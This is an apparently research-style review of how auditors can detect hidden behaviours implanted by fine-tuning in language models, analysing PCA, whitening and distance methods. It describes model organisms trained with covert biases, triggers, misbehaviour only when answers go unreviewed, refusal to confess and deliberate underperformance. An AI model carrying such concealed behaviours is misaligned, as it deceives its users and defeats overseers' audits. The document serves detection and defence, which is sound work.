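# Unsupervised discovery of hidden behaviours in fine-tuned language models, and the limits of PCA and distance methods

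## Finding a change when its topic is unknown

Fine-tuning adapts a general language model to a task by training it further on a smaller, more specialised body of text. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes how third parties modify openly published models and upload them to public hubs, and how other people then build those models into products. Fine-tuning can also leave a model with a behaviour that appears on only one subject and that its next owner does not know about. In unsupervised discovery of hidden behaviours, an auditor searches for such a behaviour without knowing its subject. The most obvious tools are two long-established kinds of statistical method. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a collection of vectors varies most, and distance methods measure how far one vector lies from another. How well they work depends largely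 on how strong the change is and how many of the auditor's prompts happen to concern its subject.

In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) built a model of this kind. They took Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, and gave one copy a standing instruction to favour Fanta. They then trained another copy, without the instruction, to match the first copy's next-word probabilities on unrelated text. The training text contained nothing in favour of Fanta, so reading it would not have exposed the bias. The researchers kept a checkpoint that often named Fanta when asked directly about its preferences, but hardly ever when asked 60 open questions on other subjects. They tested it with two automated auditors, which are language models that question a suspect model, and gave each auditor 30 sessions. Petri, with instructions rewritten to look for preferences, identified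 the bias in 33% of its sessions, and the AuditBench Investigator identified it in 17%.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports tests of DeepSeek-R1, an open model from a Chinese company, on 50 programming tasks. The model wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added context, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt placed the same tasks at an industrial control system based in Tibet. This difference appears only in the rates, so no single answer reveals it. CrowdStrike could not establish the cause. It thought deliberate training for bad code was unlikely and suggested that the difference was a side effect of training the model to respect Chinese political rules. Its researchers already suspected that politics mattered, an advantage most auditors lack. Without that suspicion, few people would think to mention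 Tibet in a programming request.

### What fine-tuning changes inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Most current language models are transformers, which process these vectors through a series of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. An activation is the vector that the model computes at a given layer and token.

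The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer computes, and most of them are in large matrices. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) in *LoRA*, leaves an original matrix W₀ unchanged and trains only a small addition. For an input z, the output becomes W₀z + BAz, where the matrix A reduces z to a small number of values, r, called the rank, and B expands them back to full width. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a width of 4,096 and a rank of 8 as examples. A and B then hold 65,536 numbers together, compared with almost 16.8 million in the square matrix they modify. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough even in GPT-3, whose vectors have 12,288 entries.

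The low rank matters to an auditor because it restricts the form the change can take. At rank one, A turns the input into a single number and B is a fixed direction, so the adapter can only add more or less of that direction. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) makes this point about image generators, and the algebra is the same for text. If the number is large on prompts about soft drinks and near zero elsewhere, the model has a topic-specific shift. Full fine-tuning has no such restriction, though it may still make a simple change.

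Researchers can grade a search method only on a model whose hidden behaviours they already know, so they use test models called model organisms. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) defines these as controlled fine-tunes with a known implanted behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 of them, covering 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattery, show up in many ordinary answers, while others, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty, may surface only in particular contexts. One of the two training recipes used rank-64 LoRA on 3,000 conversations that displayed the behaviour and 3,000 that did not, and a further round of training taught the models not to confess to it.

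Results on test models should be discounted somewhat, because a method may do well on a test model due to how the researchers made it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on narrow material leaves unusually readable traces in a model's activations, and that mixing ordinary text into the training data removes most of them.

### What the auditor has and lacks

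The auditor has the fine-tuned model under investigation (the suspect model) and can run it and record its activations. Usually the base model is available too. "Base" means the model before the fine-tuning in question, which may already be a finished chat model, such as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in the Fanta experiment. But the post *you can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to* argues that an auditor can reasonably assume at most that the suspect came from some specific base, identifiable from the suspect's architecture, and sometimes not even that. Unlabelled prompts are easier to get, for instance from public collections of chatbot conversations.

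The auditor does not know the topic and has no training data or labelled examples of good and bad answers. The auditor also does not know the trigger, the feature of a prompt that switches the behaviour on. In the test models of *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, the trigger ranges from a rare string of characters to the prompt's subject. There may also be no hidden behaviour to find. Asking the model is not much help. Fine-tuned models can sometimes describe habits they acquired in training, but *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* reports that this ability is severely limited when the habit appears only in response to a narrow trigger.

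Comparing a suspect model with a base model can help an auditor find only behaviours that the two do not share. One reader of *you can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to* illustrated this with censorship. If both models censor a subject, the comparison shows no difference. If only the base model censors it, prompts on that subject stand out even though the suspect model answers them more openly.

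Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, call detection "unsupervised" when it uses only unlabelled prompts and a reference model, with no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. Their method trains the reference model to imitate the suspect model on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the imitation fails. Unsupervised detection can still involve human knowledge, because somebody chooses the prompts, and Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that they placed a few of their 518 prompt groups close to known triggers by hand.

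*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test for a suspected behaviour without knowing what triggers it. The researchers trained five test models to misbehave only when the instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. They could not distinguish these models from clean controls using ten kinds of prompting attack, with 100 answers per model for each. They then fine-tuned a small share of each model's parameters on 450 blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, and the models that already had the behaviour picked it up faster than the controls did. An auditor with no idea what the behaviour is can't use this method, because the examples have to show it.

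### Detecting, locating and naming

People use "finding a hidden behaviour" to mean three different tasks. Detecting means deciding whether the fine-tuning changed anything beyond its stated purpose. Locating means finding the prompts where those changes appear. Naming means stating what the model does on those prompts.

Detection is harder than it sounds, because harmless fine-tuning also changes activations, so a difference between the two models proves very little. The auditor needs some idea of how large or how oddly shaped a harmless change would be. Locating the change can succeed without that knowledge. Two methods use rankings for this, though neither ranking describes the behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues rank groups of prompts, and a person then has to read the top groups and work out what they have in common. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks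 for the trigger itself, using the change in the weights to rank every token in the vocabulary without running the suspect model.

Sheshadri and colleagues score an automated investigator on whether it can name the implanted behaviour. It ends each audit with ten predictions, and a separate model checks whether any of them matches. They found that tools which brought up good evidence when tested alone often failed to improve the investigator's answers. Sometimes the investigator hardly used the tool, sometimes it could not separate useful evidence from noise, and sometimes it had the evidence but did not form a hypothesis from it. A good ranking of prompts should therefore not count as a solved audit. Naming a behaviour correctly also does not establish the motive behind it. Haselhorst and colleagues found that Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, diverged from its earlier version on prompts about sensitive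 Chinese politics, but they noted that such a comparison cannot show that anyone intended the divergence.

Principal components and distances are chiefly tools for locating. They give prompts scores, and the auditor still has to read the prompts.

### Notation and a running example

Fix one layer and one token position, such as the last token of the prompt. For a prompt x, the activation difference δ(x) is the suspect model's activation minus the base model's, at that same layer and token. A simple model splits it into four parts:

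δ(x) = c + u(x) + s(x)·v + ε(x)

The vector c is a shift common to all prompts, and it is often substantial. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* averaged the activation differences over 10,000 samples of unrelated text and could still identify the subject of the fine-tuning from the result. Such traces of a topic-specific change on unrelated prompts are called leakage, and averaging can detect them.

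The term u(x) is harmless drift that varies by topic. *You can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to* reports something similar in a clean model, with no hidden behaviour, that was fine-tuned and scored in the usual way. Some groups of prompts still ranked highest, including prompts about the legacies of sports stars. Most of the top groups dropped when the measurement was repeated with different matching prompts. The paper suggests that a few of the groups that stayed high may reflect real effects of the fine-tuning, on subjects that its data had barely covered.

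The vector v is the change the auditor wants to find, and the switch s(x) is 1 if x is on-topic and 0 otherwise. Treating the change as one fixed vector has some experimental support. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned single layers of Google's Gemma 3 12B with LoRA. They recorded the vector the adapter added at each of 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all 40 vectors lay along one line.

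The same result is a reason for caution about s(x). The Trafalgar passage had nothing to do with the training, so a vector that also appears there belongs in c rather than s(x). Wang and colleagues trained a single vector that, when added on every prompt, made the model take risks only if a trigger was present. Their preliminary evidence suggested that the condition came from later attention layers, which combine information across tokens. Where the vector is added, δ(x) would be identical for on-topic and off-topic prompts, so comparing prompts there could not separate them. An on/off switch is also cruder than LoRA, which varies the weight on a direction continuously with the input.

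Everything else goes into ε(x), which behaves as independent random noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. In real activations, however, some coordinates vary far more than others.

The running example has 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 prompts, of which 20 (2%) are on-topic, and v has a length of 10σ. The simplest version has no topic drift, and the auditor has already subtracted c. The length of v is illustrative, and 2% is probably high for a subject as narrow as one soft drink. If v is spread evenly over the coordinates, it shifts each one by about 0.16σ, which is too small to detect in any one coordinate of a single prompt.

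Yet the change is strong along the direction of v. An auditor who knew this direction could project every δ(x) onto it, and the on-topic prompts would stand ten standard deviations from the rest. An auditor who had only labels could estimate the direction by subtracting the average of the other 980 differences from the average of the 20 on-topic ones. This estimate is noisy, but new on-topic prompts would still stand out along it by about 5.7 standard deviations. An unsupervised auditor can't use either method, because they have neither the direction nor the labels.

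Without labels, a method can separate v from drift and noise only if v differs from them in a way the method assumes beforehand. The method might assume that v is large, occurs on many prompts, keeps to a few directions, or also affects unrelated text. No method can avoid making such an assumption, since *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors in classifiers are impossible to detect. Talaei and colleagues explicitly assume that the bias pushes the model's output probabilities in a few consistent directions while the other effects of fine-tuning scatter over many, and they accept that their method will miss a weak enough bias.

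## Choosing prompts and recording activations

Any method that ranks prompts also assumes that some of them concern the hidden topic or a closely related one. If none do, the method will still rank some prompts highest, but they will be irrelevant.

### Covering the topic

If one user prompt in 10,000 is on-topic, a random sample of 10,000 contains one such prompt on average, but the chance that it contains none is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. In general, if a share p of prompts is on-topic, a sample of n misses the topic with a probability of about e^(−pn). Reducing this chance to 5% in the example above takes about 30,000 prompts, of which only three would be on-topic on average. Matching the 20 on-topic prompts of the running example would take about 200,000.

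Triggers that combine several conditions are rarer still. Haselhorst and colleagues trained one model to favour redistribution only when the user both claimed to work for the US federal government and asked for a policy position. If each condition occurred independently in one prompt in 100, both would occur together in one in 10,000. An auditor can sometimes use prompts that meet only some of the conditions. For this model, prompts that met only one also ranked high. This approach is little help when the trigger is an arbitrary memorised string, because no other prompt is close to it in meaning.

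Collections of real conversations, such as WildChat, contain few prompts on niche subjects because people rarely raise them. An auditor can instead build a synthetic pool from a list of topics. Haselhorst and colleagues used a pool of 518 prompt groups, each making up about 0.2% of the prompts regardless of how often users raise its subject. But a pool built this way misses any subject left off the list, however many prompts it contains on the others. Their pool was also entirely in English, whereas WildChat covers many languages.

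Another option is to sample text from the suspect model, which may reproduce some of its fine-tuning data. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on a model that answers gushing prompts about Harry Potter with quotations from the villain, Voldemort. About 10% of its fine-tuning examples concerned the trigger or something close to it, but only one of 512 sampled texts did. If one in 512 is the true rate, another batch of the same size would have a 37% chance of missing the topic. The sampling was still useful because their method ranked that text second out of 512.

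*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a crawler that automatically searches for topics a model refuses to discuss. The crawler writes the opening words of the model's answer, such as the start of a list of forbidden topics, and lets the model continue. It keeps the first ten terms and removes duplicates. For each new term, it has the model write six requests about it and then answer them. If the model refuses at least half, the crawler uses the term as a starting point for further rounds.

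On Tulu 3 8B, an open model with public safety-training data, the crawler recovered 83% of the topics that the model was trained to refuse. Asking the model to list them recovered 77% and took fewer prompts. The crawler's advantage was clearer on DeepSeek-R1-70B, where it found refusals on Chinese politics that direct questions missed. But the crawler tests only for refusal, so it would not detect that a model recommends Fanta when discussing soft drinks.

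The wording of the prompts matters as well as their subject. Rager and colleagues first tested each term by inserting it into a fixed question, "What do you think of [topic]?", and missed refusals that depended on how the user asked, such as refusals of incomplete requests. A prompt pool that uses one template for every topic would also miss behaviours that depend on how the user asks.

### Recording matched activations

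A question about cake and a question about tax produce very different activations in any model. Because δ(x) compares the two models on the same prompt, it cancels most of that difference. The subtraction only makes sense if both models receive the same tokens, including any system prompt and chat formatting, and their activation vectors have the same width. When Haselhorst and colleagues compared a Qwen model (width 3,584) with a Llama model (width 4,096), they had to train a map between the two, and on-topic prompts stood out much less than with a Qwen reference.

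The base and fine-tuned models must also run at the same numerical precision, or the difference between their activations will mix the effects of fine-tuning with those of rounding. Perplexity, an AI search company, fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-70B to remove its censorship. Rager and colleagues found that an 8-bit copy of the fine-tuned model refused ten groups of topics that the 16-bit copy did not. The auditor should therefore record activations from the copy that people use.

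Researchers often record activations at the last token of the prompt. In these models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole prompt. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that recording there could miss a behaviour that the model computes only once it is writing its answer. They did not see this happen. Models that acted on their trigger several tokens into the answer already stood out at the last prompt token. Averaging over all tokens covers more positions but dilutes a local change. With 50 tokens, averaging shrinks a shift on one token to a fiftieth of its size, but shrinks independent noise only to about a seventh.

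Published results suggest starting with the middle layers when choosing where to record activations. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on the activations at every layer of several models, and accuracy peaked between 25% and 75% of the way through the network. This is only a starting point, because they tested what could be predicted about a text from its activations, not what fine-tuning changed. A change in activations cannot appear before the first layer that fine-tuning altered. It may also look the same on every prompt until later attention layers make it depend on the prompt, as in the risk-taking experiment described earlier.

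One run of the model computes every layer's activations, so recording several layers takes little extra compute. Activations have larger norms in later layers, so a plain sum of distances across layers would mostly reflect the last ones. *PRISM* (2026), a study of how models reason, subtracts each layer's mean and then divides the whole layer by a single number, its root-mean-square size. This makes layers comparable without changing the proportions within any of them.

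Prompts also differ in length and format. In the test with 512 sampled texts, a bare number and an arithmetic statement ranked first and third, which the researchers considered noise. This is only one small example, but it suggests that an odd format alone can produce a large difference. The auditor can give every topic the same mixture of lengths and formats, or compare scores only among similar prompts. Removing all effects of format would be a mistake, though, because they can reveal a hidden behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues also tested a Gemma 2 model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions, and the multiple-choice prompts revealed this.

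### Massive activations and outlier dimensions

One drawback of the middle layers is that they contain massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates of a few tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces them in Llama and Qwen models to one or two early blocks. The residual stream then carries them through most of the network, until late blocks cancel them. In all seven models tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed at the start of the text. Full stops and line breaks can produce them too. The same tokens often become attention sinks, which receive a large share of other tokens' attention regardless of what the sink tokens mean.

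The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same transformation to it in every prompt. A feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, then amplifies the result. Mao, Chen and colleagues traced the amplification to a single coordinate of that block's input (*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, 2026). In one example from Llama-3.2-1B, where massive activations can reach about 400, coordinate 894 was 8.8 and all the others were below 2. They found such a coordinate in all six models they tested, which had from 1 to 32 billion parameters. They also dispute part of the mechanism that Sun and colleagues proposed, because it relies on an approximation that held in only one of the six. Either way, the coordinate's position is fixed for a given model, so an auditor needs to find it only once.

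Once the massive activation has formed, the first token's vector is almost the same whatever the input. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this even in Qwen3-4B, which does not add a special start token. The vector therefore contains almost no information about the topic, yet it can dominate the statistics. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved a lower bound on this effect. In a matrix of one prompt's token vectors, a single direction accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length, where M is the squared length of the first vector and R is the sum of the squared lengths of the others. If the first vector is 100 times as long as each of 100 others, the bound is 99%, and the researchers measured jumps of 1,000 to 10,000 times. Subtracting the mean hardly helps, because the mean of 101 vectors contains only about 1% of the long one.

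Recording only the last token avoids the very large activations that can occur at the first token. Averaging over tokens includes them, and their effect then depends on prompt length, because the first token counts ten times as much in a 10-token prompt as in a 100-token one. Subtracting the base model's activations cancels only what the two models share. If fine-tuning changed a first-token value of 400 by 1%, a difference of 4 would remain at that token, and ranking prompts by the size of their average difference would partly sort them by length.

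Outlier dimensions, which are coordinates that vary far more than the rest, are a related problem that can affect the last token too. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, set the threshold at five times the average variance. They fine-tuned eight small, older models, including BERT and GPT-2, and found that outlier dimensions tended to remain outliers. Subtracting the base model's activations should therefore cancel part of their effect, but it can't cancel the variance that fine-tuning added to these dimensions in GPT-2.

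*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in more recent models, the most variable coordinate held about 9% of the total variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models. Those figures are for activations, and differences between two models may be less concentrated in one coordinate. But if one coordinate held 9% of the noise variance in the running example, its standard deviation would be about 20σ, twice the length of v. That coordinate would dominate the first principal component and account for most of the variation in distances.

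### Corrections and what they can destroy

The simplest correction is to leave out the first token. When every prompt begins with the same formatting token, this loses no information in a search for topics, because that token's activations cannot depend on the text after it. But it would discard useful evidence in a search for leakage, where researchers average over the first tokens of random text.

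Leaving out coordinates is riskier. In *Embracing Anisotropy*, Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) examined coordinate 334 of Gemma-2-2b-it, which takes an extreme value on the start token but also responds strongly to words such as "biology" and "Krebs" in a biology question, and to mathematical terms in mathematics questions. In a separate test, they set the single most important coordinate for each exam subject to zero while Qwen3-8B was running, and average accuracy fell from 73% to 22%. Deleting a coordinate from recorded vectors does not damage the model, but it removes any topic-specific change in that coordinate. *Latent Performance Profiling* uses a milder method, clipping the five most variable coordinates to three standard deviations either side of the mean. This can still remove useful information, because a rare topic may be what produced the extreme values.

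Centring means subtracting the average difference from every δ(x), which removes the common shift c. This removes little of v when on-topic prompts are rare. If 2% of prompts are on-topic, the average contains only 0.2σ of v, and the on-topic prompts keep 9.8σ. But centring also removes leakage, and it would remove v completely if every prompt in the pool were on-topic. Subtracting each topic's own average would remove the harmless drift u(x), but it would also remove v, because v is constant within its topic.

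Scaling divides each coordinate by its standard deviation so that no single coordinate dominates. If the hidden change is mostly in a coordinate that naturally varies a lot, scaling shrinks the change too. Dividing each vector by its own length instead discards any change that only makes the vector longer.

Whitening extends scaling to coordinates that vary together. The usual method, given in *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (2026), is to centre the vectors, project them onto their principal components, and divide the i-th component by √(λᵢ + ε), where λᵢ is the variance along that component and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. All the retained directions then have roughly equal variance. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) tested whitening on seven language models and found that it brought the average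 cosine similarity between random vectors close to zero. Whitening removes dominant shared directions, but it may not expose a rare change.

Whitening the pool with its own mean and variances can hide a behaviour, because the on-topic prompts contribute to the variance that whitening evens out. In the running example, the variance along v is 2.96σ², of which σ² is noise and 1.96σ² comes from the 20 on-topic prompts. Even with perfectly estimated variances, whitening would reduce the shift from 10 standard deviations to about 5.8. PCA also couldn't rank the directions afterwards, because they would all have the same variance. The auditor should therefore estimate the mean and variances on a separate set of ordinary prompts, then use them to whiten the pool under investigation.

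That separate set has to be large. After centring, activations from 1,000 prompts can vary in at most 999 of the 4,096 directions. In the remaining 3,097 or more, ε alone sets the scale. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) whitened activations using 600 prompts and a constant of 0.001, which would multiply any new variation in a direction where those prompts had none by about 32. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that whitening can over-amplify low-variance directions that may be mostly noise, and adds a constant to limit this. A larger constant reduces the amplification further but weakens the whitening.

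The alternative is to keep only the leading components. *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment* kept 256 of 768, which together held 99.7% of the variance. The rare shift in the running example accounts for only about 0.05% of the total variance, so it could easily be in the 0.3% that such a cut discards.

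## When principal components can recover a rare shift

PCA ranks directions by variance, so it can reveal a hidden behaviour only if the topic-specific shift v adds enough variance to stand out. That variance depends on both the length of v and the number of on-topic prompts.

### How the calculation works

Johnstone and Paul (2018), in *PCA in High Dimensions*, describe the standard calculation. An auditor would apply it to the activation differences as follows:

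1. Centre the differences by subtracting their average.
2. Compute the covariance matrix S = (1/n) Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ, where dᵢ is the centred difference for prompt i and n is the number of prompts. For any direction w of length one, wᵀSw is the variance of the differences along w.
3. Find the direction with the largest variance, which is the first principal component. The second component has the largest variance among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of S, and their variances are its eigenvalues.
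4. Project each prompt's difference onto a component to give the prompt a score, then read the prompts with the highest and lowest scores. Both ends matter because the sign of a component is arbitrary.

An auditor can apply the same steps to the suspect model's raw activations, which may be the only data available if the base model is missing. But the leading components of raw activations mostly reflect the prompts' topics, which are not evidence of fine-tuning. The rest of this discussion concerns activation differences.

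### Why rarity hides a large shift

The shift moves on-topic prompts by |v| along v and leaves the others unchanged. The switch s(x) equals 1 on a share p of prompts and 0 on the rest, so its variance is p(1−p), and the shift adds p(1−p)|v|² to the variance along v. *Automatic sparse PCA for high-dimensional data* (2022) gives the same term for any mixture of two groups whose averages differ.

When p is small, this variance is roughly proportional to p. In the running example it is 0.02 × 0.98 × 100σ² = 1.96σ². If half the prompts were on-topic, a shift of only about 2.8σ would add the same variance.

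With unlimited prompts, an added variance of 1.96σ² would still be enough for the first component to be exactly v, because the variance would be 2.96σ² along v and σ² in every direction perpendicular to it. But with only 1,000 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, noise can produce a much larger variance in some direction by chance, and PCA picks the direction with the largest variance in the sample. If the data were pure noise, that variance would be about (1 + √γ)²σ², where γ = D/n is the number of dimensions divided by the number of prompts. Here γ is about 4.1, so PCA would find a meaningless direction with a variance of about 9.1σ², roughly three times the true variance along v.

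### The detection threshold

Let ℓ be the variance that the shift adds, in units of the noise variance: ℓ = p(1−p)|v|²/σ². When D and n are both large, the first sample component carries information about v only if ℓ exceeds √γ. Above that threshold, the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions is

(1 − γ/ℓ²) / (1 + γ/ℓ).

The squared cosine is 1 if PCA recovers v exactly and 0 if the component is perpendicular to v. Below the threshold, its limit is 0.

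Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, discovered this sudden change in the largest eigenvalue. They proved it for complex-valued Gaussian data and conjectured that real data had the same critical value. Debashis Paul published results for real Gaussian data in 2007, assuming fewer dimensions than samples. Johnstone and Yang (2018), in *Notes on asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for spiked covariance models*, give the version that fits the running example. It holds for any positive γ and does not require the signal to be Gaussian, so it covers a shift that is either on or off.

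In the running example, √γ is about 2.02 and ℓ is 1.96. The shift must be about 10.2σ long to reach the threshold, so PCA narrowly misses the 10σ shift. A 12σ shift gives a squared cosine of about 0.20, and a 16σ shift gives about 0.46.

A squared cosine of 0.46 is easily enough for the auditor to rank prompts, even though the component is still 47 degrees away from v. With the 16σ shift, on-topic prompts move 16σ × √0.46, or about 10.9σ, along the component, while the noise along it has a standard deviation of σ. Even with the 12σ shift, they stand about 5.3 standard deviations from the rest. The auditor can also see signs of the 16σ shift, because it raises the largest sample variance to about 10.9σ², above the 9.1σ² that noise alone would produce.

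The formula holds in the limit, and with 1,000 prompts the transition is gradual. Johnstone and Paul describe a transition zone around the threshold whose width shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), which is 0.1 here. The 10σ shift falls short by only 0.06, so the first component might contain a weak trace of it. Some real prompts may also be noisier than others, for example because they are very short. *Asymptotic performance of PCA for high-dimensional heteroscedastic data* (2017) shows that estimates based on the average noise level then overstate how well PCA will do.

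The recovered direction has some error even well above the threshold. Johnstone and Lu (2009), in *Sparse Principal Components Analysis*, proved that the first component converges to the true direction only if D/n shrinks to zero. Collecting more prompts therefore does not remove the error if the number of dimensions grows at the same rate.

Below the threshold, the data may still contain information that PCA cannot extract. Suppose an auditor could average the differences over every possible group of 20 prompts in the running example. The 20 on-topic prompts would very probably produce the longest average, or close to it, because their shifts add up while the noise partly cancels. But there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ such groups, far too many to check. *Information-theoretic bounds and phase transitions in clustering, sparse PCA, and submatrix localization* (2016) proves a similar result for data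 with many clusters, which can in principle be clustered below the PCA threshold. The paper conjectures that no fast method can cluster them below that threshold.

### More prompts, or better-chosen ones

The table applies the formula to other prompt pools, still with 4,096 dimensions and even noise. The last column gives the squared cosine for the original 10σ shift.

| Prompts | On-topic prompts | Share | Shortest detectable shift | Squared cosine at 10σ |
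|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 10.2σ | 0 |
| 2,000 | 40 | 2% | 8.5σ | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2% | 5.7σ | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 6.5σ | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 4.7σ | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% | 17.9σ | 0 |
| 100,000 | 200 | 0.2% | 10.1σ | 0 |

Raising the share of prompts that trigger the shift helps more than adding prompts. If that share falls to a tenth of its previous value, the auditor needs about 100 times as many prompts to detect the same shift. The pool used by Haselhorst and colleagues shows that a share of 0.2% is realistic.

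Adding prompts on unrelated subjects makes a rare shift harder to recover. With 20 on-topic prompts, going from 1,000 prompts to 10,000 raises the threshold from 10.2σ to 17.9σ. Dong, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Kernelised covariance matrices, dimension reduction and imbalanced spectral clustering*. The covariance matrix can be written as an average over pairs of data points, and a pair from the same group contributes only noise, because subtracting one point from the other cancels whatever they share. In the running example, 96% of pairs are from the same group. An auditor might therefore do better to run PCA separately on moderately broad subsets, such as all prompts about food and drink, than on one large pool. Each subset still needs to be broad enough to include some off-topic prompts, because centring would remove v from a subset that was entirely on-topic.

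Dong and colleagues propose dropping the uninformative pairs. Two points from different groups tend to lie further apart, so their method keeps only pairs whose squared distance exceeds a cutoff. In simulations with 4,096 points and 128 dimensions, it found small groups at much smaller separations than PCA did. It would help much less in the running example, where the shift increases the average squared distance by 100σ² but squared distances vary by about 180σ² by chance. The proposed cutoff would keep about 61% of the informative pairs and 39% of the others, raising the informative share only from about 4% to 6%. The cutoff also depends on the noise level and on a minimum separation the auditor has to choose.

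The number of dimensions is sometimes much smaller than the model's width. If LoRA changed a single matrix at rank 8, and that matrix writes directly to the residual stream, the differences immediately after it span at most eight dimensions. With D = 8, 1,000 prompts and a 2% share, the threshold falls to about 2.1σ, where σ is now the variation within those eight dimensions. But the change at that point may look the same on every prompt, as in the risk-taking experiment. LoRA also usually changes many matrices, and later layers spread the effect over more dimensions.

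### When ordinary variation is larger

So far the noise has been equally large in every direction. But in real activation differences, harmless drift between subjects, languages and formats can add far more variance than the 1.96σ² from v. Outlier dimensions can too, and the one in the earlier illustration would have a variance of about 370σ².

This creates a ranking problem, separate from the threshold. More prompts may make v recoverable, but they do not raise its rank among the components. Suppose the pool covers 50 equally common subjects, and on 30 of them the harmless drift is longer than v and points in a different direction for each subject. Then v would rank about 31st. An auditor who read ten prompts at each end of the first 50 components would read 1,000 prompts, as many as the running example contains.

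A component might also mix subjects. If two shifts add nearly the same variance, the data hardly determine the directions of the components within the plane the shifts span, and PCA may return two mixtures of them. On-topic prompts would then appear at the top of a list alongside prompts on an unrelated subject.

Low-variance components can matter as well. *Dimension reduction for model-based clustering* (2015) describes a 1983 example from Chang with two groups in 15 dimensions. A plot of the first two components does not show the groups, and separating them requires the first and last components. Keeping just the top few components is safe only if the hidden change is among the largest sources of variation, which an auditor has no reason to assume.

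### Contrastive PCA

One way to deal with ordinary variation is to measure it elsewhere and subtract it. *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2017) uses a target set, which may contain the pattern of interest, and a background set, which should contain only the nuisance variation. It computes a covariance matrix for each and finds the direction w of length one that maximises

wᵀ(C_target − αC_background)w.

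The number α sets how heavily the method penalises background variation. At α = 0, the method is ordinary PCA. As α becomes very large, the method discards every direction in which the background varies and applies PCA to what remains. *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction for Discriminative Analytics of Multiple Datasets* (2018) states that the method assumes the nuisance patterns in the target are also present in the background.

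The auditor's hardest task is choosing the background. If it is a second random sample of prompts, 2% of them may be on-topic too, and subtracting it cancels v along with the nuisance variation. A set of arithmetic exercises would probably avoid the hidden topic, but it would lack most of the subjects and formats whose variation the auditor wants to remove. The auditor could also run a harmless fine-tune of the same base model on the same prompts and use its activation differences as the background, which works to the extent that the two fine-tunes drift in similar ways.

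Even a perfect background leaves sampling error. Suppose a nuisance direction has a variance of 50σ² in both sets, and each set has 1,000 prompts. If the data are Gaussian, the difference between the two estimated variances has a standard error of about 3.2σ², more than the 1.96σ² that v adds, so with α = 1 the nuisance direction could still outrank v. Raising α to 1.2 subtracts a further 10σ² from the nuisance direction but only 0.2σ² from v and every other quiet direction, which puts v above the nuisance direction. The best α depends on variances the auditor doesn't know, so it is sensible to try several. *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* reports that different values sometimes reveal different structure in the same data.

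Contrastive PCA does not help with rarity. If the noise were equal in every direction, there would be no nuisance variation to subtract, and sampling error in the background data would only add noise.

### Sparse PCA

Sparse PCA reduces the number of dimensions before looking for components. In Johnstone and Lu's version, the analyst first writes the data in a basis where the signal should occupy few coordinates. The analyst then calculates the variance of each coordinate, keeps the k with the largest variances, and runs PCA on those alone. Finally, the analyst sets small entries of the resulting components to zero. If the signal is sparse enough, this recovers the true direction even when dimensions far outnumber samples.

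Whether it would help in the running example depends on how v is distributed across the coordinates. If v is spread evenly over all 4,096, it adds about 0.0005σ² to each coordinate's variance. The standard error of a variance estimated from 1,000 prompts is about 0.045σ², so selecting coordinates by variance would be little better than selecting at random.

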